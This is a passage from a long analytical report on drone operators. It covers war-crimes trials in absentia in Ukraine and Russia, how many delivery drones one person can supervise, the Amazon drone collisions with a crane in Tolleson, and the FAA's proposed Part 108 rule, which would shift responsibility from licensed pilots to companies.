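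UNN's *The case against 10 Russian servicemen over drone attacks on civilians* reports allegations including attacks on a man and a woman in a central street, a man walking his dogs, and civilian vehicles. Prosecutors also say that one of the servicemen twice attacked rescuers responding to earlier shelling, and that a munition fell near a hospital and marked ambulances. The men allegedly used drones that drop munitions and FPV drones that explode on impact, some of them controlled through a fibre-optic cable. The cable usually gives a clear picture until impact, so a defendant who used one would find it difficult to blame a poor image.

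None of this has been proved in court. The public announcements mostly describe what the group did, but the court will need evidence of what each man did. Footage from the regiment's drones might show that an attack was deliberate without showing who was controlling the drone.

The charge is violating the laws and customs of war under the first part of Article 438 of Ukraine's criminal code. The Prosecutor General's Office used the second part, which covers war crimes that include intentional murder, against Zharkikh. On the charge as announced, the court will not have to decide whether any of the ten committed murder. The choice of the first part is a little surprising because in June the Prosecutor General, Ruslan Kravchenko, said that pedestrians on the central street, the man with the dogs and rescuers had all been killed (Romanenko, 2026, *Ten Russians identified over drone "safari"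 attacks on civilians in Kherson Oblast*). The later account of the indictment lists injuries, some of them life-threatening, but no deaths.

The SSU notified the men of the accusations in absentia, and the authorities have not announced any arrests. The men are probably still out of Ukraine's reach. No verdict had been reported by late November 2026.

### Russian sentences against Ukrainian drone operators

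Russian courts have also sentenced Ukrainian drone operators and their commanders in absentia, many of them over attacks on Bryansk, a Russian region bordering Ukraine. The details below come from Russian officials' announcements, carried by Russian outlets:

| Defendant | What the authorities said he did | Sentence | Outlet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrii Dzianyi and Serhii Burdeniuk | Organised four drone attacks on Russian airfields in 2022 | Life for each | Life.ru |
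| Kostiantyn Huliavskyi | Dropped munitions on a village in January 2025 | 18 years | RIA Novosti |
| Oleksandr Klymovets | Used a drone to direct rocket fire at a village; one person died and one was injured | Life | RIA Novosti |
| Dmytro Prymakov | Attacked an area around two villages in October 2025; one person died | Life | Life.ru |
| Viktor Dimukov | Dropped a munition near a village; one person died and three were injured | Life | RT |

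The sentences continued through the autumn. On 30 November 2026 RT reported another life sentence in absentia, for an operator named Hennadii Tretiakov.

In March 2026, a Russian court also sentenced Robert Brovdi, the head of Ukraine's drone forces, in absentia to 18 years for aiding terrorism, according to UNN's *A court in Russia has in absentia sentenced Robert Madyar Brovdi*. In a second case, investigators accuse him of illegally ordering drones to lay mines near settlements in the Kursk region, where an explosion killed a Russian television correspondent. That accusation is closer to the war crimes in the table of liability because it concerns an order that allegedly endangered civilians.

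The Commission tried to investigate Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in occupied territory, but could not corroborate them because Russia gave it neither access nor answers. Russia has ignored 41 of the Commission's requests since 2022, according to Møse's statement in Pitsuriak and Kovalenko. For the October 2025 report, the Commission interviewed people who had left the occupied areas, but none had directly seen such an attack. The allegations remain unverified, but have not been shown to be false.

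### How the trials compare

The biggest difference is in the charges. Ukraine accuses Russian operators of war crimes, so its prosecutors must show that they attacked people or things protected by the law of war. Most of the Russian announcements describe the attacks as terrorism, a charge that can cover fighting an enemy army. In Prymakov's case the authorities also counted the danger to Russian soldiers and the disruption of their duties. The two colonels received life sentences for attacks on airfields, and a military airfield is normally a lawful target. Soldiers are generally immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but a terrorism charge of this kind can lead to punishment just for fighting.

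That objection does not settle every Russian case, because several involve civilian deaths. A Ukrainian operator who deliberately attacked a village's residents would be guilty of a war crime, whatever a Russian court called it.

It is also much easier to judge the evidence in Suminin's case than in the Russian ones. IWPR's account describes the fragments, witnesses and messages that led to his conviction. The Russian announcements include dates, places and sentences, but not how investigators identified the operators or established what the operators could see. The courts may have had evidence on both points, but outsiders cannot assess it from the announcements. No court has yet publicly tested the evidence against the ten Russians either.

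Both countries hold these trials without the defendant present, which is a serious weakness. An absent defendant cannot question witnesses, explain a message or tell a lawyer that someone else was flying. International human rights law gives defendants the right to be present, and the best safeguard for someone convicted in absentia is a full retrial after arrest. IWPR reports that Suminin's 12-year sentence will start on the day of his arrest, but does not mention a retrial.

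Both sides provide some safeguards. At Zharkikh's trial, the court heard a request to acquit him for lack of evidence, and the verdict could be appealed within 30 days (IWPR's *Life Sentence Issued in First Verdict Over Kherson Shelling*). Prymakov's sentence was also open to appeal when the Russian court announced it. However, a Russian operator convicted in Ukraine can eventually complain to the European Court of Human Rights about an unfair trial, while a Ukrainian convicted in Russia over an attack in 2025 cannot, because Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

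## One pilot overseeing many delivery drones

Trevor Wischnewsky supervises food deliveries around Dallas for the drone company Flytrex. He watches up to ten drones at once and normally steers none of them. He mostly decides whether to override software that is usually right, whereas a drone operator in Kherson aims one aircraft through its camera and decides what it will hit.

### A shift at Flytrex

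MIT Technology Review profiled Wischnewsky in October 2026, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the article. The magazine compares his job to air traffic control. He sits in an operations centre and follows each delivery using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors. The six-rotor drones deliver within three miles.

Runners, rather than the pilot, bring the food to a launch site, where the bag goes on a hook on the drone, according to CBS News' *Delivery expansion for North Texas drone food delivery company*. Each site can handle 15 to 20 drones. They fly at 200 to 400 feet and up to 34 mph, and recharge for about seven minutes after each drop. In bad weather, a person makes the delivery instead.

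At full speed, a drone flies three miles in a little over five minutes. If ten drones were flying to the edge of the delivery area and back, there would be a take-off, drop or landing roughly every 20 seconds, not counting time spent hovering. Nobody could check each of those carefully for a whole shift, so the pilot has to look for the flight that is going wrong. Weather is the most common cause of problems. Once, the wind picked up seconds after a drone took off, and Wischnewsky stepped in and brought it back safely.

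Zipline, Amazon and Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also deliver around Dallas. The companies' drones share their positions over a network, which helps them avoid each other. sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a Flytrex press release, reports nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlap with other operators' flights. That is over 300 a day, far too many for pilots to coordinate by telephone.

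The number of drones per pilot matters a great deal to the business. Suppose a pilot costs $40 an hour and each drone makes three deliveries an hour. The pilot's pay comes to about $13 per delivery with one drone per pilot and $1.33 with ten. CBS News reported that Flytrex charged customers a $2 delivery fee.

### Approvals, training and controls

A US company that carries other people's goods by drone for payment beyond visual line of sight needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules that also cover small charter airlines. It also needs exemptions from rules that assume a crew on board. By November 2024, five companies had Part 135 certification for this kind of delivery with pilots managing several aircraft, according to *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025). All five could fly only in limited areas.

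The approvals are quite specific. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2024) covers proposed changes to Amazon's permissions for one drone, the MK30, at one site in Tolleson, Arizona. Amazon had already announced in May 2024 that the FAA would let it fly beyond visual line of sight. To get that permission, it had shown inspectors that its drones could avoid aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon.

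Training rules for air carriers do not suit this work well, since they cover tasks such as evacuating an aircraft. The FAA's *Petition for Exemption* (2019) lists 19 rules from which Wing wanted relief, all about training. This was only Wing's request, but it shows how much of the conventional syllabus the company thought needed changing.

Flytrex requires its pilots to hold the FAA's certificate for small commercial drones and complete an FAA-approved course lasting several weeks. The certificate involves a written exam but no flying test, so the course has to prepare pilots to take over a drone if necessary. Wischnewsky had more experience than the certificate calls for, because he was already training as a commercial pilot and flight instructor when he applied.

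Wing and Zipline pilots also supervise automatic flights rather than steer with joysticks. They can intervene by giving a drone an instruction, such as to return to base, and the software works out how to follow it.

Pilot-to-drone ratios are hard to compare between companies. One Flytrex pilot's peak is ten drones at once, which may be well above his average and below what the FAA would allow. A company could also count drones sitting on a charging pad, or have several pilots share a group of drones so that no pilot has a fixed number.

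### The fan-out formula

Researchers estimate how many drones one person can manage by dividing activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a drone can keep working from the start of one period of the pilot's attention until it needs the next. Interaction time is how long each of these periods of attention lasts.

If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention in every 300, the fan-out is 300 ÷ 30 = 10 drones. The pilot is then busy for all 300 seconds, with no time to talk to the launch site, check the forecast or drink water. The pilot can also manage ten drones only if they need help one at a time.

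If a gust makes all ten drones need help at once and the pilot spends 30 seconds on each, the last one waits 9 × 30 = 270 seconds, and the average wait is 135 seconds. At 34 mph, a drone can travel about two and a half miles in 270 seconds, which is most of Flytrex's delivery radius.

The formula also leaves out switching time. A pilot who turns to another drone has to find it on the map, remember what it was doing and work out what is wrong. If that takes 10 seconds, each drone takes up 40 seconds of the pilot's time, and the fan-out falls to 7.5. If a gust left ten drones needing help at once, the last would wait six minutes.

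An average interaction time of 30 seconds can hide an occasional ten-minute emergency among many five-second checks, and the other drones get no attention during that emergency. The formula also treats neglect as lost working time. That is reasonable for a robot that can wait on the ground, but a drone uses up its battery while it waits.

Saephan and Sadler of NASA cite earlier research in which remote pilots performed worse when they were busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. In the example above, each drone takes 10% of the pilot's time, so the sensible range would be four to seven drones. With only two, the pilot would be idle for 80% of the shift and might stop paying attention.

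### Waiting times, and what sharing drones gains

NASA researchers use the term "m:N operations" for operations in which a team of *m* pilots shares *N* aircraft. Saephan and Sadler examined how quickly tasks accumulate, using data from an earlier experiment in which 12 licensed pilots each managed four or twelve simulated air taxis between San Jose and San Francisco. The pilots had to ask air traffic controllers for permission at each stage, so every northbound flight required seven radio calls.

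Pilots overseeing twelve aircraft rated their workload close to the top of the NASA-TLX scale. Replacing some or all speech with text messages did not significantly reduce workload. Pilots often made mistakes, such as using the wrong call sign, even with only four aircraft.

Delivery pilots rarely have to make radio calls like these, so the experiment does not show that twelve delivery drones are too many. But the method can be used for other tasks. Saephan and Sadler measured 1,075 calls, which lasted an average of 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 with twelve. They then modelled the pilot as a cashier serving a line of customers who arrive at random.

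In this model, the average wait before the pilot starts on a task is the average task time multiplied by *ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of time the pilot is busy. If two equally busy pilots take tasks from one shared line, the multiplier becomes *ρ*² ÷ (1 − *ρ*²). For tasks of 13.6 seconds, the formulas give these waits:

| Share of time busy | One pilot | Two pilots sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
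| 40% | 9 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 70% | 32 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 90% | 122 seconds | 58 seconds |

When a single pilot goes from being busy 70% of the time to 90%, drones wait nearly four times as long for attention, so adding a couple of drones to a busy shift can lengthen waits far more than adding them to a quiet one. If two pilots share their drones, the wait falls by more than half because a pilot with nothing to do can help a colleague. In practice the gain would be smaller, since the second pilot must first find out what the drone was doing, and handovers also cause errors.

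Sharing helps much less when a gust hits all the drones at once. Two pilots with twenty drones in trouble would still need 270 seconds to reach the last two. The model assumes that tasks arrive independently, and Saephan and Sadler acknowledge that its assumptions are restrictive.

Some researchers think the ratio of pilots to drones gets too much attention. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) questions whether it drives workload at all in highly autonomous systems. A NASA-sponsored working group has suggested that the number of problems needing a person matters more than the number of aircraft. According to Commercial UAV News, the group has dropped "m:N" from its name and no longer focuses only on the ratio.

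On an ordinary shift, a pilot with twenty drones that almost never need help has an easier job than one with three unreliable drones. But the number of drones per pilot still determines the worst case, because a pilot with twenty drones can have twenty emergencies at once.

### Experiments with more than one drone

*A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* (Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues, 2022) describes another NASA experiment. Researchers closed areas of airspace without warning during simulated deliveries, so that participants had to reroute several drones at once. They varied how many drones were affected and whether software helped with the new routes. Because of the pandemic, participants took part remotely and told a researcher in the laboratory which commands to enter.

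Software support made rerouting faster and more efficient, and participants reported a much lower workload. Participants nearly always kept the drones out of the closed areas without help, so the software made no significant difference to this. The task may have been too easy to show a difference in safety. Hills and other terrain made rerouting harder, as participants often had to send a drone more than one new route.

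Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, looked for the point at which people lose track of the drones they are supervising. Six professional drone pilots wore headsets showing a three-dimensional miniature of a city and supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers tested the pilots' situation awareness by asking them what was happening.

The pilots could keep track of five to ten drones at once. With more, they tended to wait for alerts and react. This is a sensible way to cope, but they would miss a problem that the software did not detect.

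The display's design affected this too. In an early version, the view automatically centred on the selected drone and followed it, which helped pilots take control but made them lose sight of the rest of the fleet. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler zoom. They also limited pilots to flying one drone by hand at a time, while the others continued, held position or returned home by themselves.

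A study of six pilots is too small to base a legal limit on, and its drones were not making deliveries. Still, the result suggests that Flytrex's peak of ten drones is near the most a person can follow in detail.

Vibrating alerts might help pilots notice problems while they are looking at something else. In the vest experiment by Wang and colleagues, participants who wore the vest while watching the drone scenario gave the same average awareness score with or without the screens. Seeing the other drones probably adds some awareness, so the equal scores may reflect the rating method more than the value of the screens. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest increase in workload.

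The vest warned of hazards around a single vehicle. Its back panel showed their direction, and its front panel showed whether they were above or below the vehicle. A pilot with ten drones would first need to know which drone was in danger. In early tests, Wang and colleagues found that sweeping vibrations confused people when there were several hazards, so they switched to simple pulses. Alerts for a whole fleet could cause the same confusion.

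*Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) makes the largest claim, that one person can deploy 100 robots. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker studied one commander directing a mixed swarm of real flying and driving robots during a military field exercise at a US Army urban training site. They estimated the commander's workload from several components, including mental and physical effort. The estimates often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

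This does not mean that a delivery pilot could look after 100 drones. The commander gave group orders, such as to surround a building, and software assigned robots to carry them out. Such a mission can succeed even if some robots fail, but a delivery company has to fly every drone over other people's houses and bring it down safely.

### Bainbridge's "ironies of automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained why supervising automation can be harder than it looks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about industrial plants, but her argument applies to any job in which a person waits for a machine to need help:

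1. Designers automate the tasks they understand well. The operator gets whatever is left, including the situations nobody knew how to automate.
2. The operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. But skills fade without use, and the automation has taken over the practice.
3. Someone who has been steering already knows what the system is doing. Someone who has only been watching needs time to work it out, often in the middle of an emergency.
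4. People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep this up for much more than half an hour.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators can provide some of the missing practice, but only for faults that someone has anticipated.

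Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated system often rely on skills they learned before it existed. This may be true of delivery drones. Wischnewsky learned to fly in aircraft, but a pilot hired in ten years may have done little except watch a map. A company's early safety record might therefore depend partly on experience that its training courses do not provide.

### The industry's reply

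Drone companies can answer that their pilots do not have to rescue the aircraft. Unlike an airliner, a drone with rotors can hover. It can also return to base or land on the nearest clear ground. It has to be able to do these things without a pilot anyway, because the radio link might fail in an emergency. If the software can handle every emergency by landing, the pilot's lack of practice matters less.

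In *Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies* (The Infinite Loop by Nebius, 2026), Bobby Healy, the founder of the delivery company Manna, says that Manna keeps all its safety functions on board the drone because "networks can never be reliable". Human supervisors watch from the ground, but the drone detects obstacles by itself. Manna had completed more than 250,000 deliveries by July 2026, although that figure is little evidence of safety without a count of accidents.

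An incident in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 supports the reply. An Amazon drone clipped an overhead cable, and Amazon said the drone then landed safely by itself, as designed. The damage was minor, and Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB left the matter to the FAA. Flying also says Amazon prepares its drones by simulating problems such as fog and blocked landing areas.

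Automatic landing is safe only if the software detects the ground correctly. Bloomberg reported that two MK30s crashed within minutes of each other at Amazon's Oregon test range in December 2024, because faulty sensor readings in the rain caused their software to register a landing and switch off the motors in mid-air. The crashes weaken the industry's case for relying on automatic landing, but they do not show that a more skilled pilot would help, because no pilot could have recovered the drones once the motors were off.

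### Two drones and a crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the NTSB's records, has a factual narrative for each drone. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground staff scan the area from a rooftop and see no obstruction |
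| 07:30–08:00 | Workers put up the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone sets off |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet before the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone sets off |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to fall, dropping from about 200 feet to 60 in four seconds |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with it about 160 feet beyond the crane |

The crane was about 197 feet high, and the drones' planned route was at about 200 feet. The crane operator thought the drones had hit it at 150 to 165 feet. The air was calm and visibility was ten miles, so the weather does not explain the collisions.

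Amazon's staff scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. This procedure had a latent failure, because a mobile crane can go up after one scan and come down before the next. The crane in this case was also just short of 200 feet, the height at which builders generally have to notify the FAA, so Amazon could not count on a warning from the agency.

The narratives do not explain why the MK30s failed to avoid the crane. Neither drone landed safely, and a battery caught fire. The NTSB recorded no injuries, but Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* mentions local reports that one person was treated for smoke inhalation. The industry's reply is weak in this case because an emergency landing can help only if the drone recognises the emergency, and these two seem to have recognised it too late or not at all.

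The first collision does not support Bainbridge's argument about lost practice either. The drone hit the crane 99 seconds after setting off. A remote pilot watching a map would have had little chance of knowing the crane was there, and hand-flying skills would not have helped the pilot detect it.

The drone in the second collision was still on the ground when the first one disappeared. It took off more than seven minutes later, according to NTSB Reports, so someone could have prevented the crash by keeping it on the ground. This fits Bainbridge's claim that automation leaves people the cases its designers have not covered. Somebody had to decide whether one missing drone was an isolated fault or a danger to the next one, and then stop a fleet that was otherwise working normally.

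It is harder to tell whether a person failed to stop the second flight, because the narratives do not mention the remote pilot. They do not include whether an alarm sounded, how many other drones the pilot was watching, or whether the same pilot was responsible for both flights. An experienced pilot with a clear alarm and nothing else to do should have stopped the second flight, but one who was watching several other drones and had only a vague message about a lost signal might reasonably have started by checking the link.

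The accident also shows why fan-out is a poor guide to safety. Drones in a fleet run the same software, use the same maps and often follow the same routes, so a problem that affects one is likely to affect the next. Amazon could reduce this risk without relying on the pilot's alertness. When a drone disappears, software could hold every other drone due to pass that spot until someone finds out what happened, although a false alarm would delay some parcels.

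### Who answered for the collisions

Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them the day after that. The company had already finished its own review. According to Particle.news, it found no fault in its systems but added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions.

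Amazon's finding is hard to reconcile with the change it made. The scans were part of the system, and Amazon would not have needed more inspections if the old ones had been good enough. The drones themselves may well have worked as designed, as the lever at Nogales did.

The NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause. They name Amazon as the operating organisation but no pilot. Nobody became what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it. This may be because the pilot had no controls to misuse and had not visibly done anything.

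Amazon is mostly responsible for the first collision, since it chose the route, the height and the times of the scans. US rules also make the remote pilot in command responsible for a flight, but it would be unfair to blame the pilot for a crane that Amazon gave them no practical way to see. The second collision could be partly the pilot's fault if the console clearly showed that a drone was down and the pilot had the authority and time to stop the next one.

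## The US proposal to replace the licensed drone pilot with a responsible company

Most commercial flights by US drones under 55 pounds come under Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which has been in force since 2016 and makes one licensed person responsible for each flight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for flights beyond visual line of sight. It would make the operating organisation responsible instead, and nobody there would need a pilot's licence. The FAA had not published a final rule by 3 December 2026, and the final rule may differ from the proposal.

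### The licensed pilot under Part 107

The licence is called a remote pilot certificate. Applicants must be at least 16, know English and have no medical condition that would make them unsafe. They must also score at least 70% on a test of 60 multiple-choice questions. The test covers airspace, weather, loading, radio procedures, emergencies, maintenance, night flying, and the effects of drugs and alcohol.

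No examiner watches the candidate fly, so someone who has never held a controller can pass the test. Pilots then take a free online refresher course every two years. The FAA leaves it to pilots and their employers to make sure the pilots can handle a drone. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, there were more than 430,000 registrations under Part 107.

Every flight needs a remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for it and has final authority over it. This pilot must make sure the drone will not endanger people, property or other aircraft if it goes out of control for any reason. An unlicensed person may work the controls only if the pilot is supervising and can take over immediately. In an emergency, the pilot may break any of the rules as far as the emergency requires.

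Two other limits in Part 107 rule out large automated fleets. Someone on the team must be able to see the drone with their own eyes, and a pilot may fly only one drone at a time. The FAA can waive both limits if an applicant shows that the flights would still be safe. Drone light shows rely on waivers of the one-drone limit, and many police programmes on waivers of the line-of-sight rule. But the FAA cannot use a Part 107 waiver to let a company carry other people's goods for payment beyond visual line of sight, so delivery companies have needed air carrier certificates.

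Waivers are slow for companies that need many of them. *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from Pilot Institute, which sells drone courses, gives the example of a pipeline operator with 20 waivers for its inspections. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry's trade association, AUVSI, calls the current system a "patchwork" that has limited how far companies can expand.

### Permits and certificates

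According to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025), Part 108 would cover drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and fly no higher than 400 feet. The drones could not carry passengers. The company would need a permit for lower-risk work, or a certificate for larger fleets, heavier drones or busier places.

Pilot Institute lists these limits for the main kinds of permit:

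| Work | Most drones allowed | Heaviest drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb |
| Surveying and inspection | 25 | 110 lb |
| Public-interest work, such as disaster response | 25 | 110 lb |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb |

A crop-spraying drone could be much heavier than a delivery drone because it would have to stay away from groups of people. A company would generally need a certificate to fly within half a mile of 100 or more people. The FAA would examine certificate applicants more thoroughly than permit applicants, but often would not limit the size of their fleets. A permit would last two years.

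The manufacturer would also take on some of the responsibility. It would declare that the drone met standards the FAA had accepted, and publish a manual stating how many drones one person could oversee, which would in effect set the legal limit. That makes sense, because the manufacturer knows best how often the software needs help. But Amazon, Wing and Zipline all make their own drones. Each would be setting a limit that affects its own staffing costs, so the FAA would need to check the evidence behind the number.

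### The supervisor and the flight coordinator

The company would have to appoint an operations supervisor to look after safety, security, training and compliance with the rules. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA's description of the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the drones. Part 107 describes the pilot in command in almost the same words. The proposal would give the pilot's authority to a manager who may be in a different building from the person watching the flight.

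Supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and the company would decide whether they had enough. As the law firm Perkins Coie points out, the proposal has no equivalent of the Part 107 licence.

A flight coordinator would watch the flight and could oversee several drones, intervening when necessary. The drone would have to stay stable by itself, even in bad weather or after an equipment failure. Its controls would give the coordinator only limited ways to intervene, an approach the FAA calls "simplified user interaction". For example, a coordinator might be able to order a drone to land but not steer it by hand.

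According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, certificate holders would need a supervisor and a coordinator, neither of whom would need a pilot certificate. Hobbyists with a recreational permit would not need a supervisor, but would still have to keep the drone within 10 nautical miles of the coordinator.

The proposal is less clear about how closely anyone would have to watch an automated fleet. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts found this part inconsistent. In some situations, such as when the system had passed a particular validation check, one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet of highly automated drones. The final rule would need to settle how much monitoring is required, because a coordinator who is responsible for a flight but does not have to watch it may not notice when to intervene.

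### Training, hours and records

Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience with the same make and model of drone, supervised by someone already qualified. They would then need five hours every 12 months to stay current. The company would decide most of their other training. Autonomy Global's *FAA’s Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes this as recurrent training that depends on each person's role.

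The required five hours is less than one working day and might not include an emergency. A coordinator watching ten drones that each make three deliveries an hour would see 150 flights in that time. If one flight in 1,000 needed a person to step in, the coordinator would have only about a 14% chance of seeing it happen. Bainbridge warned that automation removes the practice people need for emergencies, and that warning applies directly to this requirement. Five hours in a simulator full of faults would prepare a coordinator much better than five uneventful hours with the fleet.

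Certificate holders would also need a formal training programme and a safety management system, which is an organised way of finding hazards, reducing risks and checking that the fixes work. The FAA presents these as extra requirements for certificates, so a company with 100 delivery drones on a permit could avoid both. Its supervisor would still have to make sure that staff were properly trained. One hundred drones is a large fleet to exempt from a safety management system, which might have led Amazon to ask what could change between its two daily scans for obstacles in Tolleson.

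The proposal is stricter than Part 107 on working hours, which Part 107 does not limit. According to Pilot Institute, Part 108 would limit work to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and require ten hours' continuous rest in every 24 and at least one day off a week. These limits would stop the worst overwork, but a 14-hour day is about as long as the Air Force's overstretched drone pilots were working in 2015.

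The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) already screens applicants for a Part 107 licence. Under the proposal, coordinators and supervisors would not need a licence, so they would go through a separate TSA security assessment. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* adds that companies would need policies to keep intruders out of their drones, networks and buildings.

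Companies would also have to keep the FAA informed:

- They would report total flight data every month and list all their drones once a year.
- They would report an emergency departure from the rules within ten days, and a security incident within 96 hours.
- Manufacturers would collect flight data, keep it for at least two years and give it to the FAA on request.

Under Part 107, a pilot has to report an accident only if it causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property. The FAA could use the proposed reports to work out what share of flights go wrong. The NTSB asked for similar reporting after the Nogales crash.

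### The same flyaway under each rule

A flyaway is a flight in which a drone stops responding and leaves its planned route. Suppose a company's inspection drone loses its link, flies past its landing site and comes down on a parked car, hurting nobody. In the first version of this example, the company has a line-of-sight waiver, and in the second it has a Part 108 permit.

| Cause | Who answers to the FAA under Part 107 | Who answers to the FAA under Part 108 |
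| --- | --- | --- |
| The person at the console ignored a clear warning | The pilot, who could face a fine or lose their licence | The company and its supervisor; the coordinator has no licence to lose |
| Office staff loaded an out-of-date return route | The pilot, who should have checked it; the company could also lose its waiver | The company and its supervisor |
| The manufacturer's software failed without warning | The pilot is still the responsible person, but has a good defence | The manufacturer, for its declaration that the drone met the standards; the company too, if it had ignored earlier failures |

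The second cause shows why the proposal is attractive. Office staff may change hundreds of routes a week, and a pilot with ten drones cannot check them all. Holding the company responsible puts pressure on the people who can improve the process.

The FAA can now ground one careless pilot without stopping anybody else's work, a power it might lose under Part 108. It could suspend the company's permit, but this would ground the whole fleet and punish careful staff too. A fine would be more proportionate, though a large company might treat it as a business cost. The company could also fire a careless coordinator, but without a licence record, a new employer might not find out why.

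The change would make less difference to the owner of the car. Who pays for damage depends mostly on state negligence law, not FAA rules, and an employer is usually liable when an employee is careless at work. The owner would probably claim against the company with or without the change.

Part 108 would make the coordinator less likely to become one of Elish's moral crumple zones, but the supervisor could become one instead. A supervisor who asked for more staff and did not get them would still be "the final authority" when an overworked coordinator missed an alarm. The FAA could reduce this risk by guaranteeing supervisors the right to ground the fleet and requiring companies to record any request for more staff that they turn down.

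### Does automation make the licence unnecessary?

The FAA proposed dropping the licence mainly because the person now does less. In its introduction to the proposal, quoted by Pilot Institute, it wrote that with increasing autonomy "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes the change as a move from certifying individuals to holding organisations accountable.

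This argument is stronger than it may sound to a conventional pilot. Applicants for a Part 107 licence do not take a flying test, so dropping the licence would not remove any proof that a person can fly. The exam also does not cover how to supervise ten drones or what a particular company's alarms mean, both of which a good company course would teach.

Some aviation jobs require a licence even though the person never touches the controls, including those of air traffic controllers and airline dispatchers. Dispatchers plan flights, watch for trouble and share responsibility for each flight with the captain. The FAA licenses them individually after a course of at least 200 hours, a written test and a practical test. Dispatchers and controllers protect hundreds of passengers at a time, while a delivery drone may carry only a meal. The FAA could reasonably cite that difference to justify not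 licensing staff who oversee small drones over thinly populated areas, but the argument is weaker for a 1,320-pound drone or a large fleet over a city.

Regulators can require both a responsible company and a licensed pilot, as they do for airlines. An airline holds its own certificate and is responsible for its training, but each of its pilots still needs a licence.

An outside examiner is most useful when a company is short of staff, because the company then has the strongest reason to pass someone who is not ready. The examiner also has to finish before the person starts work, which did not happen with the pilot at Nogales. Under Part 108, most companies would not need an outsider's approval for each coordinator.

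FAA inspections could make up for some of this, especially at certificate holders, and the monthly data might reveal a company with too many problems, but both would usually take effect only after the person had started the job. Keeping the present written test for coordinators would be cheap and ensure they all had some knowledge of weather and airspace, but it would not test whether they could handle an emergency. A short practical assessment in the company's own simulator, with an outside examiner choosing the faults, would help more. It could test the decision that mattered at Tolleson, whether to stop the next flight when a drone disappears.

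### Pilots' objections over right of way

Pilots' organisations and labour groups have pushed back hard on another part of the proposal, which would sometimes give drones priority over crewed aircraft. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to all of them. Under Part 108, a drone would still give way to any aircraft that is:

- taking off from or arriving at an airport or heliport;
- in the controlled airspace around busier airports;
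- over the most crowded places; or
- broadcasting its position electronically.

Anywhere else, an aircraft that was not broadcasting its position would have to give way to the drone. A farmer's old aeroplane or a low-flying helicopter could therefore lose its priority.

The National Agricultural Aviation Association argues in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Crop-dusting pilots fly close to the ground, where they have to watch for wires and trees. A small drone is hard to see from a moving cockpit, and a duty to give way is of little use if the pilot cannot see the drone.

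The case for the change is that a broadcast lets a drone avoid an aircraft long before either could be seen. Pilots could carry an approved portable device instead of installing expensive equipment. This would reduce the number of aircraft that drones cannot detect, but devices break and people forget to switch them on. In the most crowded places, drones would have to detect aircraft that were not broadcasting. The pilots' objection would be easier to answer if the FAA required this everywhere, at least for larger drones, although the extra sensors would add weight and cost.

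This dispute also concerns the loss of the licensed pilot. Part 107 relies on a person who can see the sky around the drone and has passed a test on right-of-way rules. Part 108 would rely on software, position broadcasts and data companies that warn of conflicts between flights. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, drone companies could buy this service or provide it themselves. After a collision, investigators might need to find out whether the other aircraft was broadcasting, whether the drone received the signal, and whether the data company had the right flight plan. The coordinator may not have been able to check any of these in time.

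### Licences in other countries

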